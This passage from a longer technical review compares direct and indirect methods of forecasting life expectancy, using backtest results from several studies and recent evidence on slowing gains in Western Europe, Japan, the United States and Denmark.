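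For other formulas, R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) uses a Taylor series to approximate the average of f(x) as f(μ) + ½vf″(μ), where f″ is the second derivative. The plug-in forecast is therefore too low where the formula curves upward, as the exponential does, and too high where it curves downward.

Life expectancy has both kinds of curvature, so the size of its bias depends on how errors at different ages are related. If all log death rates move together along a Gompertz curve, e0 is almost linear in their common level. With b = 0.1, a most common age at death of 85 and the same yearly standard deviation of 0.05, the bias after 50 years is less than one day.

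If the errors at each age are independent instead, high and low rates average out over a person's life. People then face rates about 6% above those converted from the forecast logs. With an average of ten years lost per death, the plug-in forecast of e0 is about 0.6 years too high. Errors that last for decades are probably closer to the first case, so plug-in bias is unlikely to explain much of the gap between direct and indirect forecasts of life expectancy, which can be several years.

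### Forecasting the median

Plug-in bias matters only when the forecast is meant to be the mean. If half the possible values of a log death rate lie below μ, half the possible death rates lie below exp(μ), so exp(μ) is the median death rate. The same holds for any formula that always rises, or always falls, with a single uncertain quantity. In the Lee–Carter model, e0 falls whenever the index rises, provided all the sensitivities are positive, so putting the median index into the life table gives the median e0 without correction. The median minimises the expected absolute error, while the mean minimises the expected squared error, so there is no reason to correct for plug-in bias when a backtest is scored by MAE.

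This does not hold for formulas with several uncertain inputs. Adding medians does not give the median of the total, as the textbook chapter *Transformations and adjustments* warns, although adding means does give the mean. If 100 independent series each have a median of 1 and the 50-year uncertainty from the table, ignoring error in the drift, their medians add up to 100, but the median of their total is about 106. A forecaster who uses several indices, or a separate model for each age, can avoid the problem by simulating many possible futures, calculating e0 in each one, and taking the mean or median of the results.

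Correcting the forecast with an estimated factor is less reliable. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl simulated 10,000 samples of 100 observations each and forecast up to 16 periods ahead. For the stationary series, the correction did not improve accuracy. For series with stochastic trends, the uncorrected forecasts generally had the lower RMSE, and the difference grew with the horizon. However, the correction helped slightly at short horizons for a pure random walk. The results were much the same for American data on investment and national output.

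The correction fails because the forecaster has to estimate the variance, and small errors in the model build up over time. Suppose a series is a random walk, which carries over all of its previous value, but the forecaster estimates that it carries over 1.02 times that value. Over 50 years the estimated variance is then about three times too large, and the correction adds 21% to the forecast when it should add 6%. Fixing the multiple at 1, as in a random walk with drift, avoids this particular mistake.

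## Accuracy tests on life expectancy, from one year to fifty

Life-table arithmetic and the theory of forecast errors explain why direct and indirect forecasts differ, but not which will be more accurate. Several researchers have run backtests to find out, all using the Human Mortality Database, a collection of death rates and life tables for 48 mostly rich countries and regions. Their tests differ in the countries, the decades and the versions of each method, and these choices affect the results at least as much as the choice between direct and indirect forecasting.

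### One year and ten years ahead

Shang compared 14 methods for women and men in 14 developed countries. Ten of the methods were indirect and four were direct: random walks with and without drift, ARIMA models, and exponential smoothing, which gives recent years the most weight. Each method first used data up to 1987 to forecast 1988 and 1997. Shang then added one year of data at a time until the forecasts reached 2007, so each method produced 20 one-year forecasts and 11 ten-year forecasts for each population.

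The table shows mean absolute errors in years for eight of the methods. Shang averaged the errors in remaining life expectancy across all ages from 0 to 104 and weighted the countries by population.

| Method | Route | Women, 1 year | Men, 1 year | Women, 10 years | Men, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Direct | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Random walk without drift | Direct | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
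| Exponential smoothing | Direct | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1.22 |
| Lee–Miller | Indirect | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Booth–Maindonald–Smith | Indirect | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Lee–Carter, original version | Indirect | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, all data | Indirect | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1.20 | 1.86 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, data from 1950 | Indirect | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 1.06 |

One year ahead, the direct method, a random walk with drift, and the Lee–Miller method were almost equally accurate. The direct method's average error was smaller by about one day for women and three days for men. Ten years ahead, Lee–Miller's average error was smaller by 0.13 years for women and 0.06 years for men. Lee–Miller had the smaller error in ten of the 14 countries for women, but in only seven of 13 for men.

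That last count leaves out Icelandic men. The published Lee–Miller error for them equals the average of the other 13 countries to four decimal places at both horizons, so it is probably a filler value. Iceland is too small to affect the weighted averages. If every country is weighted equally, the direct method is slightly more accurate for men at ten years, with an error of 0.96 against 1.00.

The error of a one-year forecast depends mostly on the starting point, since leaving out the drift adds only 0.03 or 0.04 years. Lee–Carter and Hyndman–Ullah do badly at this horizon largely because they start from fitted death rates, while Lee–Miller and the random walks start from observed values. The difference in error between Lee–Carter and Lee–Miller, both indirect methods, is many times larger than the difference between the best direct and the best indirect method.

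At ten years, accuracy depends on the trend and the data used to estimate it. The random walk with drift used each country's whole series, which begins in 1751 for Sweden and 1816 for France, while Lee–Miller used only data from 1950 onward. Discarding the data before 1950 cut the Hyndman–Ullah method's error for women by almost two thirds. Shang did not fit the random walk to the shorter series, so part of Lee–Miller's advantage at ten years may come from its starting year rather than its use of death rates.

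Both leading methods underestimated men's life expectancy. Ten years ahead, the random walk's forecasts were too low by 0.90 years on average and Lee–Miller's by 0.83, which is nearly all of their absolute error. Men's life expectancy was rising faster than it had in the past, and both methods missed this because they extend past trends, the random walk in life expectancy and Lee–Miller in death rates. For women, the forecasts were too low by only 0.19 and 0.08 years, respectively.

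The two methods differed much more in the width of their prediction intervals. In ten-year forecasts for men, the 80% interval extended 3.7 years either side of the forecast for the random walk with drift and 0.7 years for Lee–Miller. Lee–Miller's intervals were far too narrow and contained only about a quarter of the outcomes. The random walk's intervals were too wide in 12 of the 14 countries, probably because long data series include epidemics and wars. Its intervals extended 4.6 years either side for Sweden, but only 0.9 for Canada, where the data begin in 1921.

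Shang did not test whether the differences in accuracy were statistically significant and warned that another forecasting period might give different results. Most methods made their largest ten-year errors below age 60, so the errors in life expectancy at birth were probably larger than the averages in the table.

### Up to 25 years: opposite results for women and men

Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues backtested the same five straight-line models whose forecasts they had compared, using data from 1960 onward for 18 countries. They forecast periods of 5 to 25 years, all ending in 2014. The table gives the RMSE in years, averaged over countries and periods.

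| Series extended | Route | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | Direct | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Survivors to each age | Indirect | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Deaths by age | Indirect | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| Probabilities of dying | Indirect | 0.52 | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| Death rates | Indirect | 0.52 | 1.31 | 0.91 |

The direct model is more accurate on average over both sexes, but the results for men and women are opposite. The researchers also used a statistical procedure that repeatedly discards the worst model until the remaining ones don't differ significantly in accuracy. For men, the direct model remained in 15 of the 18 countries and the death-rate model in one. For women, the direct model remained in four countries and the death-rate model in 11.

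Men's life expectancy rose unusually fast between 1990 and 2014, as men closed part of the gap to women. Extending a straight line in life expectancy gives higher forecasts than extending straight lines in log death rates, so it came closer to the unexpectedly high outcome for men. For women in most countries, the outcome was closer to the lower forecasts. The test mainly measures how well high forecasts did in this period, whether they were direct or indirect. The survivors model is indirect but also gives high forecasts, and over both sexes its error is within 0.04 years of the direct model's.

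The pattern can reverse in individual countries. For Japanese men, the direct model's error was 1.25 years, against 0.59 for the forecast based on death rates, probably because Japan's rapid early gains made the direct model's line too steep. For Portuguese men, the direct model's error was 0.44 years, against 1.50.

The average forecast horizon across all the periods is only eight years, although the longest period is 25 years. A 5-year period contains forecasts for one to five years ahead, with an average horizon of three years, and a 25-year period has an average horizon of 13. Every period ends in 2014, so all of them include 2010–2014, but only a few include the early 1990s.

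Pascariu tested a more elaborate direct method, the double-gap model, against Lee–Carter in 38 countries and regions. He fitted both models to data starting in 1950 and ending in 1985, 1990, 1995 or 2000, then forecast the remaining years to 2014, so the longest horizon was 29 years. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a percentage of actual life expectancy at birth. At a life expectancy of 80, a 1% error is 0.8 years.

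| | Women, double-gap | Women, Lee–Carter | Men, double-gap | Men, Lee–Carter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 populations | 1.40% | 1.08% | 2.06% | 2.73% |
| United States | 1.14% | 0.67% | 0.37% | 1.24% |
| France | 0.35% | 0.30% | 0.51% | 1.69% |
| Sweden | 0.83% | 0.28% | 0.52% | 2.02% |

Here too the direct method, the double-gap model, was more accurate than Lee–Carter for men but less accurate for women. Lee–Carter's forecasts for men were 1.69 years too low on average, while the double-gap forecasts were 0.09 years too high. The double-gap model allows for men catching up with women, while separate Lee–Carter models for the two sexes do not.

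For women, the double-gap forecasts were 0.31 years too high on average and Lee–Carter's were 0.51 years too low. The double-gap model had a larger typical error but a smaller bias because more of its errors cancelled between countries, which does not make its forecast for any one country more accurate.

For remaining life expectancy at 65, which matters more for pensions, the two methods were about equally accurate for women, with errors of 3.62% and 3.63%. For men, the double-gap model was more accurate, with an error of 5.87% against 6.96%. These percentages are higher than those for life expectancy at birth mainly because remaining life expectancy at 65 is only about 20 years.

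The agreement between these two tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both end in 2014 and draw on many of the same countries, so both cover the same period of fast gains among men. The result could easily be the opposite in a future period if men's gains slowed.

Both direct and indirect forecasts are also less accurate when a trend changes. The life expectancy of Danish women almost stopped rising in the 1980s and early 1990s and then picked up again, while that of British women rose fairly steadily. In the test by Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues, the direct model's error was 0.96 years for Danish women and 0.40 for British women. The death-rate model's errors were 1.17 and 0.65 years.

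Bohk-Ewald and Rau (2017), in *Probabilistic mortality forecasting with varying age-specific survival improvements*, chose these two populations to test their own indirect model. It forecasts the rate of mortality improvement at each age, and can adjust one country's trend towards that of others, such as Denmark's towards Sweden's. In forecasts for 1991–2011, it did at least as well as Lee–Carter and the UN's Bayesian model, which forecasts life expectancy directly. But a forecaster has to anticipate the change in trend and choose the reference countries, and Bohk-Ewald and Rau accept that both judgements are subjective. They are also easier to make knowing that Denmark recovered than they would have been in 1991.

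### Up to 50 years, with data from 1900

A 50-year backtest that ends in 2014 can only fit models to data up to 1964. To leave enough years for fitting, Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues ran a second test on data starting in 1900, which they had for eight countries: Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The forecast periods ranged from 5 to 50 years. The table compares the average RMSEs with those for the same eight countries in the first test.

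| Series extended | Women, data from 1960, up to 25 years | Women, data from 1900, up to 50 years | Men, data from 1960, up to 25 years | Men, data from 1900, up to 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (direct) | 0.56 | 3.23 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| Death rates | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.39 | 1.97 |
| Deaths by age | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Survivors to each age | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.10 |

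For women, the direct model's error rose almost sixfold. It was at least 2.57 years in every country and reached 4.07 in Italy, where the survivors model's error was 0.37. No indirect model had an error above 1.58 years for women in any country.

For men, the direct model remained slightly more accurate than the death-rate model on average and beat it in five of the eight countries. In six countries, the direct model was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. But the survivors model had a much smaller average error than the direct model.

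The fall in child deaths early in the century probably caused the failure for women. Vaupel and Canudas Romo's figures for Sweden show how this could happen. Life expectancy there rose from 53.4 years in 1903 to 71.9 in 1953, or 0.37 years per year. A line through those two points reaches about 88.6 in 1998, but the actual figure was 79.3.

Death rates kept falling at a similar pace, but each fall added less to life expectancy once few children were dying. Indirect forecasts account for this by using a life table, but extending a straight line through past life expectancy does not.

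The researchers probably made the error larger by fitting the line with a regression, which need not pass through the last observed value. If life expectancy rises by 0.37 years per year for 50 years and then by 0.16 per year for another 50, a regression line through the whole century rises by 0.265 per year. The line runs below the data in the middle and above them at both ends, so the forecast starts 2.6 years too high.

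If life expectancy keeps rising by 0.16 years annually, the forecast will be 5.3 years too high after another 25 years. A random walk with drift has the same slope here but starts from the last observation, so it would be only 2.6 years too high. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues report that using a random walk with drift doesn't change their conclusions, but the size of the direct model's error can depend a good deal on this choice.

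Men's life expectancy rose fast late in the test period, which probably brought the outcome closer to the direct model's steep line. If so, the model's respectable result for men was partly luck, because the line was steep due to falling child mortality before 1950, whereas the later gains came from men catching up with women.

This second test changes both the horizon and the starting year, so the failure for women can't be attributed to the horizon alone. In 1964, a forecaster had to choose between a very short history and one dominated by falling child deaths. There are now more than 70 years of data since 1950, so forecasters can avoid most of this problem by starting in 1950, although life expectancy since then has not followed a straight line in every country.

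The published errors in both tests are averages over horizons, so they cannot be used to find the horizon at which one approach becomes more accurate than the other. Suppose one method has an error of 0.2 years at 5 years ahead and 1.2 at 25, while another has errors of 0.6 and 0.8. Both average 0.7, but the first is more accurate at 5 years and the second at 25. Even in the test that extends to 50 years, the typical forecast is for only about 14 years ahead.

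### Short and long horizons measured separately

In *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, Samuel Clark compared four methods on 9,507 forecasts for 48 countries and regions, with horizons from 1 to 50 years. He measured errors in the average of women's and men's life expectancy at birth and reported them separately for short and long horizons.

The direct method in Clark's test is a Bayesian model like the UN's, which forecasts women's life expectancy from its current level and men's from the gap between the sexes. The indirect methods are Lee–Carter, Hyndman–Ullah and his own flow-field method, which assumes that each country's mortality will decline along the path typical of the other countries. All figures in the table are in years.

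| Method | Route | MAE, 1–5 years | MAE, 26–50 years | MAE, all horizons | Bias, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | Direct | 1.095 | 7.125 | 4.764 | +3.307 |
| Lee–Carter | Indirect | 1.471 | 6.014 | 3.818 | −3.205 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | Indirect | 1.092 | 6.791 | 4.094 | −3.534 |
| Flow field | Indirect | 2.984 | 5.010 | 4.100 | +1.058 |

In the first five years, the direct model was as accurate as Hyndman–Ullah and better than Lee–Carter by 0.38 years. At 26–50 years it had the largest error of the four models, 18% above Lee–Carter's and 5% above Hyndman–Ullah's. This contradicts the claim that direct forecasts are more accurate than indirect ones at long horizons.

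The crossover Clark reports at about 12 years is where his own method becomes more accurate than the other three. Lee–Carter becomes more accurate than the Bayesian model at some point after the first five years. At the long horizon, the indirect methods differ from one another by up to 1.8 years, more than the 1.1 years between the direct model and Lee–Carter.

Averaged over all horizons, the direct model's forecasts were 3.3 years too high, while Lee–Carter's and Hyndman–Ullah's were 3.2 and 3.5 years too low. Clark attributes the direct model's bias to its failure to capture how the gap between women's and men's life expectancy has narrowed since about 2000.

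That explanation seems to have the wrong sign. If the women's forecast is too high by w years and the forecast gap between the sexes is too wide by g years, the average of the two sexes is too high by w − g/2 years. A gap that wrongly stays wide therefore lowers the average forecast. For the average to be 3.3 years too high, the women's forecasts must have been more than 3.3 years too high.

A more likely cause is that the Bayesian model makes future gains depend on the level of life expectancy and not on the date. Clark points out that countries at a given level gained much faster in the middle of the twentieth century than they have recently, so his own method gives recent decades more weight. A model that gives the fast decades equal weight will tend to forecast too much improvement for later years.

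Clark attributes the Lee–Carter forecasts being too low to a slowdown in the decline of mortality. But a slowdown would make the forecasts too high, because the extrapolated death rates would fall too far. Forecasts that are too low suggest that, on balance, mortality declined faster after the data ended than before, at least at the ages that mattered most.

Clark's test also used a weak version of Lee–Carter, which leaves out the adjustment of the index and starts from fitted death rates. In Shang's test, that version had by far the largest one-year-ahead errors of the 14 methods, at 1.28 years for women and 1.36 for men, about nine times those of Lee–Miller. The direct model's early lead over Lee–Carter would probably shrink or disappear if Lee–Carter started from observed rates.

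The mix of forecasts also changes with the horizon. Clark made forecasts every ten years from each country's data, starting once 20 years were available. Testing a 50-year forecast therefore requires at least 70 years of data, and the 26–50-year band includes no forecasts made from 2000 onward. Within each band, all four methods forecast the same cases, so the comparison between them is fair. But the long-horizon errors come from earlier decades and from countries with long records, so they may be a poor guide to the accuracy of a forecast made now.

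Accuracy depends on the period being forecast. In a separate check on 45 countries, Clark's version of the Bayesian model forecast life expectancy from 2000 with a mean absolute error of 0.48 years. This error is less than half the model's error at horizons of one to five years in the main test, which includes much older forecasts.

Clark tested his own version of the UN's model rather than the UN's published forecasts, because the UN's software uses data for about 200 countries and he could not restrict it to the 48 that the other methods used. His version reproduces the original formula for expected gains almost exactly but is fitted to the 48 countries alone. This smaller, mostly European set gives the model less varied data.

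He also let all countries share the parameters for the early part of the curve, because life expectancy in all 48 is now above 55 years. Sweden's was below 55 in 1903, however, so this simplification may have made the older forecasts less accurate. Each forecast used the parameters estimated for the nearest decade, a shortcut that favoured the model because a forecast from 1997 could use parameters based on data up to 2000.

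### The tests side by side

Errors in the table below are in years unless marked with a percentage sign. Where a test separates the sexes, the figure for women comes first. The tests use different error measures and periods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Western European countries appear in every test, so the rows are not independent.

| Test | Horizon | Populations and years forecast | Direct | Indirect | Smaller error |
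|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang | 1 year | 14 countries, 1988–2007 | Random walk with drift: 0.14, 0.14 | Lee–Miller: 0.14, 0.15 | Practically tied |
| Shang | 10 years | 14 countries, 1997–2007 | Random walk with drift: 0.44, 0.93 | Lee–Miller: 0.31, 0.88 | Indirect, narrowly for men |
| Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues, data from 1960 | Average over periods of 5–25 years | 18 countries, 1990–2014 | Straight line: 0.67, 0.92 | Death rates: 0.52, 1.31 | Indirect for women, direct for men |
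| Bohk-Ewald and Rau | Up to 21 years | British and Danish women, 1991–2011 | UN Bayesian model | Lee–Carter; their own model | Their own model at least as good as the other two |
| Pascariu | Average over periods of up to 29 years | 38 countries and regions, to 2014 | Double-gap: 1.40%, 2.06% | Lee–Carter: 1.08%, 2.73% | Indirect for women, direct for men |
| Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues, data from 1900 | Average over periods of 5–50 years | 8 countries, 1965–2014 | Straight line: 3.23, 1.81 | Death rates: 0.96, 1.97; survivors: 0.61, 1.10 | Indirect (survivors) for both sexes |
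| Clark | 1–5 years | 48 countries and regions, sexes averaged | Bayesian model: 1.10 | Lee–Carter: 1.47; Hyndman–Ullah: 1.09 | Direct tied with Hyndman–Ullah |
| Clark | 26–50 years | 48 countries and regions, sexes averaged | Bayesian model: 7.13 | Lee–Carter: 6.01; Hyndman–Ullah: 6.79; flow field: 5.01 | Indirect |

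## Whether the straight-line trend in life expectancy holds

A direct forecast extends life expectancy in a straight line, so it assumes that the yearly gains stay the same. An indirect forecast calculates life expectancy from death rates that fall at a constant rate at each age, which usually implies that the gains shrink. At a horizon of fifty years, which forecast is closer depends mostly on whether the gains stay the same or shrink.

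A temporary break is harder for both direct and indirect forecasts to handle. Suppose life expectancy rose by 0.2 years a year to 80 and then stood still for the last 10 of the 40 years of data. If it resumes its old pace, it will reach 90 in fifty years. The average gain over the 40 years is only 0.15 years a year, so a straight line at that rate gives 87.5. An indirect forecast fitted to the same years will also be too low, probably by more. A break like this does not in itself favour either method, but a forecaster will do better with a long history or good evidence that the cause will pass.

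A gradual slowdown and a temporary break in the trend can look much the same in the latest years of data, so demographers can agree about the recent figures and still disagree about the forecast.

### How straight the record line was

The main evidence for steady gains is Oeppen and Vaupel's record line. They defended it in a chapter of Bengtsson's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006) against the objection that the gains from reducing child mortality can be made only once. They wrote that gains among the old replaced those among children as the latter ran out. For Japanese women, remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from 13 years in 1950 to 22 about half a century later, and their chance of living from 65 to 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

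Oeppen and Vaupel also pointed to the poor record of forecasters who expected a limit. In 1997 the official Japanese forecast of life expectancy in 2050 was 82.95 years for the two sexes combined, while extending the fall in Japanese death rates since 1950 gave 90.91. The higher forecast was indirect, so official forecasts at the time were low more because of beliefs about limits than because of the use of death rates.

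Ronald Lee, of the Lee–Carter model, examined the line in another chapter of Bengtsson's volume. He calculated how fast the record rose in three periods, in years per year:

| Period | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1900 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1900–1950 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1950–2000 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The men's record clearly rose more slowly after 1950. The trend in the women's record is less clear. In the flexible curve Lee fitted to it, the yearly gain more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925 and then fell substantially. But a 25-year moving average was so uneven that he thought one could argue for either a straight line or a bend.

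Lee also checked whether steady falls in death rates could have produced the straight-line trend. He took the average rate of decline at each age in Sweden from 1861 to 1961 and applied those rates for 200 years from 1861. The simulated life expectancy rose quickly and then more slowly, and came close to a straight line only in the last fifty years. In reality, death rates among the old began to fall faster just as those among the young became too low to affect life expectancy much. Lee could not explain why life expectancy had risen so evenly, so he saw no reason to expect the trend to continue or to stop.

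Even if the record keeps rising in a straight line, life expectancy in a single country may not. The statistician Juha Alho, also writing in Bengtsson's volume, compared women in 18 industrialised countries with a record line that rises by three months a year. He left out Japan as an outlier. The 18 countries were on average 2.0 years below the line in the early 1950s and 3.9 years below it in the late 1990s. A forecaster who had expected them all to keep pace with the line would have been about two years too high, on average, after 45 years. That is a modest error over that period, although errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The forecaster would also have needed to know the line's slope in the 1950s, whereas Oeppen and Vaupel estimated it from data up to 2000.

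Bengtsson offered an explanation for why leading countries fall behind. By the 1980s, life expectancy was levelling off in Norway, Sweden, Iceland and New Zealand, all former record holders, and the straight-line trend in the record would have ended if Japan had not overtaken them. Japanese women's life expectancy had risen by 20 years between 1950 and 1984, or about 0.6 years per year, because death rates were falling quickly across a wide range of ages.

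Bengtsson thought Japan also benefited from having relatively few old people. Those who had survived harsher times were probably robust, and the country could spend more on the care of each. He expected this advantage to fade and Japan's gains in life expectancy to slow in their turn. If he is right, record life expectancy will keep rising in a straight line only as long as new countries can catch up with the leader and overtake it, and eventually there may be no such countries left.

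### Slower gains since 1990

In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published an analysis of data from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Over 29 years, that is an average gain of 0.22 years per calendar year, close to the pace of the record line.

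Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible in this century* (2024) reports that life expectancy rose more slowly in every population in the latest decade than in the 1990s. In almost all of them, the gain in the latest decade was less than 0.2 years per year.

Olshansky had argued since 1990 that life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of around 85. He thinks medicine has already prevented most of the early deaths it can, and that ageing now limits how much further progress against disease can add. He told the University of Illinois Chicago that the limit is "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", because treatments that slow ageing might raise it. The figures are good evidence of a slowdown but weaker evidence for this explanation. In the United States, for example, life expectancy stagnated in the 2010s mainly because of rising drug deaths and a failure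 to reduce deaths from cardiovascular disease, neither of which is a biological limit.

The American case also shows how far a straight line can miss. Lee reported three forecasts of life expectancy in 2030 for the two sexes combined. White's linear trend gave 83.3 years, the original Lee–Carter forecast about 81.8, and the Social Security Administration's 2002 projection about 79.5. In the agency's life table for 2023, the average of the male and female figures is 78.4. American life expectancy would have to rise by 0.7 years every year to reach White's figure by 2030, and by almost 0.5 to reach the Lee–Carter figure. Only the Social Security Administration's projection, the lowest of the three, is still easy to reach.

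Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis replied to Olshansky and his colleagues in *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* (2024). They accepted that further progress will be difficult, but argued that forecasters should also consider optimistic scenarios based on history and on the leading groups within countries.

In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) have since measured progress in such groups by calculating life expectancy for 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. The table gives the average yearly gain in days.

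| Regions | 1992–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, highest tenth | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, all regions | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Women, lowest tenth | 94 | 75 | 39 |
| Men, highest tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, all regions | 101 | 100 | 65 |
| Men, lowest tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 |

Gains in life expectancy fell by more than half in the lagging regions and by much less in the leading ones. Bonnet and colleagues describe progress in the leading regions as remarkably stable and infer that life expectancy can continue to rise. Their description fits men better than women, whose gains in the leading regions fell by a third between the last two decades.

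The highest regional life expectancy for men rose by 82 days a year over the whole period, almost exactly the slope of Oeppen and Vaupel's record line for men. For women it rose by 49 days a year, compared with 89 on the record line. A rise of 49 days a year adds 6.7 years to life expectancy over fifty years, close to what the UN's long-run assumption for leading countries implies. Women's life expectancy may therefore keep rising in a straight line, but much more slowly than a forecaster would predict by extending the record since 1840.

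The regions with the highest life expectancy are an imperfect guide to a country's future, because healthy and prosperous people may move to them. The western part of inner London, for instance, had the record male life expectancy in 2019.

The slowdown is strongly associated with mortality at ages 55–74, which rose across large areas, particularly in Germany and France. An indirect forecast would not have predicted this rise if it assumed that death rates at each age would keep falling at their past pace. A direct or indirect model fitted to the years of rapid improvement before 2005 would probably have forecast too much progress for the 2010s.

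The data in both this study and Olshansky's end in 2019, so COVID-19 cannot have caused the slowdown they found. The data also cannot show whether gains after the pandemic returned to the pace of the 2010s or to the faster pace of the 1990s.

### Forecasts for people already born

Period life expectancy can slow for a while without much effect on how long any generation lives. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, therefore studied cohort life expectancy among women in 23 high-income countries. The highest national figure rose by an average of 0.46 years per birth year from 1900 to 1938. The researchers used six methods to forecast mortality over the rest of the lives of women born between 1939 and 2000, and calculated how fast the highest figure would rise across those birth years.

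| Method | What the method extends | Gain per birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, for comparison | Cohort life expectancy | 0.46 |
| CP-splines | Smoothed death rates by age | 0.29 |
| C-STAD | Ages at death within cohorts | 0.28 |
| Lee–Carter | Death rates by calendar year | 0.27 |
| Compositional method | Life-table deaths by age | 0.24 |
| UN projections of 2024 | Period life expectancy | 0.23 |
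| Linear Lee–Carter | Death rates by cohort | 0.22 |

If the straight-line trend continues, cohort life expectancy reaches 100 for women born in 1980. In the other methods' forecasts, no cohort born up to 2000 reaches 100.

Andrade and colleagues used the CP-splines forecast to compare the two groups of cohorts in Switzerland and find which ages were responsible for the slowdown. The average gain fell from 0.52 years per birth year to 0.20. Ages under 5 account for 54% of the fall, ages 5 to 20 for 16%, 20 to 40 for 18%, 40 to 60 for 7%, and later ages for 5%.

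The 70% due to ages under 20 is the most certain part of the result, because everyone in these cohorts has already lived through those ages. Doubling the forecast pace of improvement at all the remaining ages raised the Swiss gain only to 0.32.

The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems, because five of them are indirect and the UN's direct method has slower gains in leading countries built into it. Some of the methods have also produced forecasts that were too low in the past. Andrade and colleagues used all but the UN's method to forecast life expectancy for cohorts born in 1919–1938, whose outcomes they could observe. In the best-performing countries, the Lee–Carter forecasts missed by an average of 2.37 years, mostly by being too low. For the cohorts of 1939–1958, the Lee–Carter forecast is 3.01 years below the straight line, so an error of the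 same size would explain 79% of that gap. For CP-splines the share is only 13%, which makes its forecast of a slowdown more convincing.

It is also easy to read too much about period life expectancy into these results. Suppose death rates shift to older ages by s years of age per calendar year, and the typical length of life rises by c years for each later birth year. People born one year later then die 1 + c calendar years later, so

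c = s(1 + c), or s = c / (1 + c)

Cohort gains of 0.22 to 0.29 correspond to period gains of about 0.18 to 0.22 a year. These period gains are upper estimates, because part of the cohort gain came from lower child mortality. Even so, the top of the range is about as steep as the record line since 1950. The study is strong evidence against extending the cohort trend of 1900–1938, but weaker evidence against extending a period trend fitted to recent decades.

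### Denmark's temporary break

*Potential gains in life expectancy by reducing inequality of lifespans in Denmark* describes how life expectancy stagnated among Danish women from 1975 to 1995 while it kept rising in Norway and Sweden. It then recovered, and since the mid-1990s Danish life expectancy has risen by roughly 0.22 years per year.

A simplified version of this history shows how much the choice of years matters. Suppose life expectancy rose by 0.2 years per year from 1960 to 1975, stayed constant until 1995, and then rose by 0.22 years per year until 2016. The table gives the random-walk drift a forecaster would estimate at two dates.

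| Data begin in | Yearly gain estimated in 1995 | Yearly gain estimated in 2016 | Forecast gain, 2016–2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.086 | 0.136 | 6.8 years |
| 1975 | 0 | 0.113 | 5.6 years |
| 1990 | 0 | 0.178 | 8.9 years |

A forecaster who relied only on recent data in 1995 would have expected no progress, but life expectancy rose by 4.6 years over the next 21 years. In 2016, relying on recent data gives the highest forecast, because most of the period since 1990 was one of recovery. Indirect forecasts have the same problem, since they estimate the improvement at each age from the same years.

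Forecasts from the real Danish data behave in the same way. Across eight direct and indirect methods, starting the data in 1960, 1975 or 1990 changes a method's forecast for 2066 by 0.3 to 5.7 years. Every method gives its highest forecast when the data begin in 1990, the starting year used in Denmark's official projections. The choice of method matters about as much. With data from 1960, forecasts of women's life expectancy in 2066 range from 87.2 years with Lee–Carter to 95.3 with a straight line rising at the pace of the record.

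Backtests of 20-year Danish forecasts generally favour long fitting periods. This is expected after a temporary break in the trend, because a long history dilutes the bad years. But using a long history makes forecasts worse when the trend changes permanently. Jarner fitted the Lee–Carter model to mortality data for American men from 1950–1980, 1960–1990 and 1970–2000, and each later period gave a higher forecast of remaining life expectancy at 60. All three forecasts were still too low, because death rates at old ages kept falling faster than before.

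A forecaster in 1995 could have found some evidence in the death rates that the break in Denmark's trend would be temporary. Bohk-Ewald and Rau trace the break mainly to women born roughly between the two world wars, whose survival stagnated or worsened in the 1980s and early 1990s. Smoking was an important cause. As later generations replaced these women at the ages where most deaths occur, their effect on life expectancy was bound to fade. A model of life expectancy alone cannot detect this difference between generations, although a direct forecast that ties Denmark to the record or to its neighbours can still predict a recovery.

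The same check would help with the present slowdown in Western Europe. If the rise in mortality at ages 55–74 belongs to particular generations, as it did in Denmark, it should move to older ages with them and eventually disappear. If each new generation reaching 55 has mortality no lower than the last, the slowdown is more likely to persist, and a forecast based on data from 1960 onward will overestimate life expectancy.

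## Population size and fertility

In most tests, extending the trend in total population has been about as accurate as projecting each age group, even though nearly everyone who will be over 20 in twenty years is already alive. That should make age detail even more useful for forecasting population size than it would have been in Denmark, where knowing which generations had high mortality could have helped a forecaster.

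### Projecting a population by age

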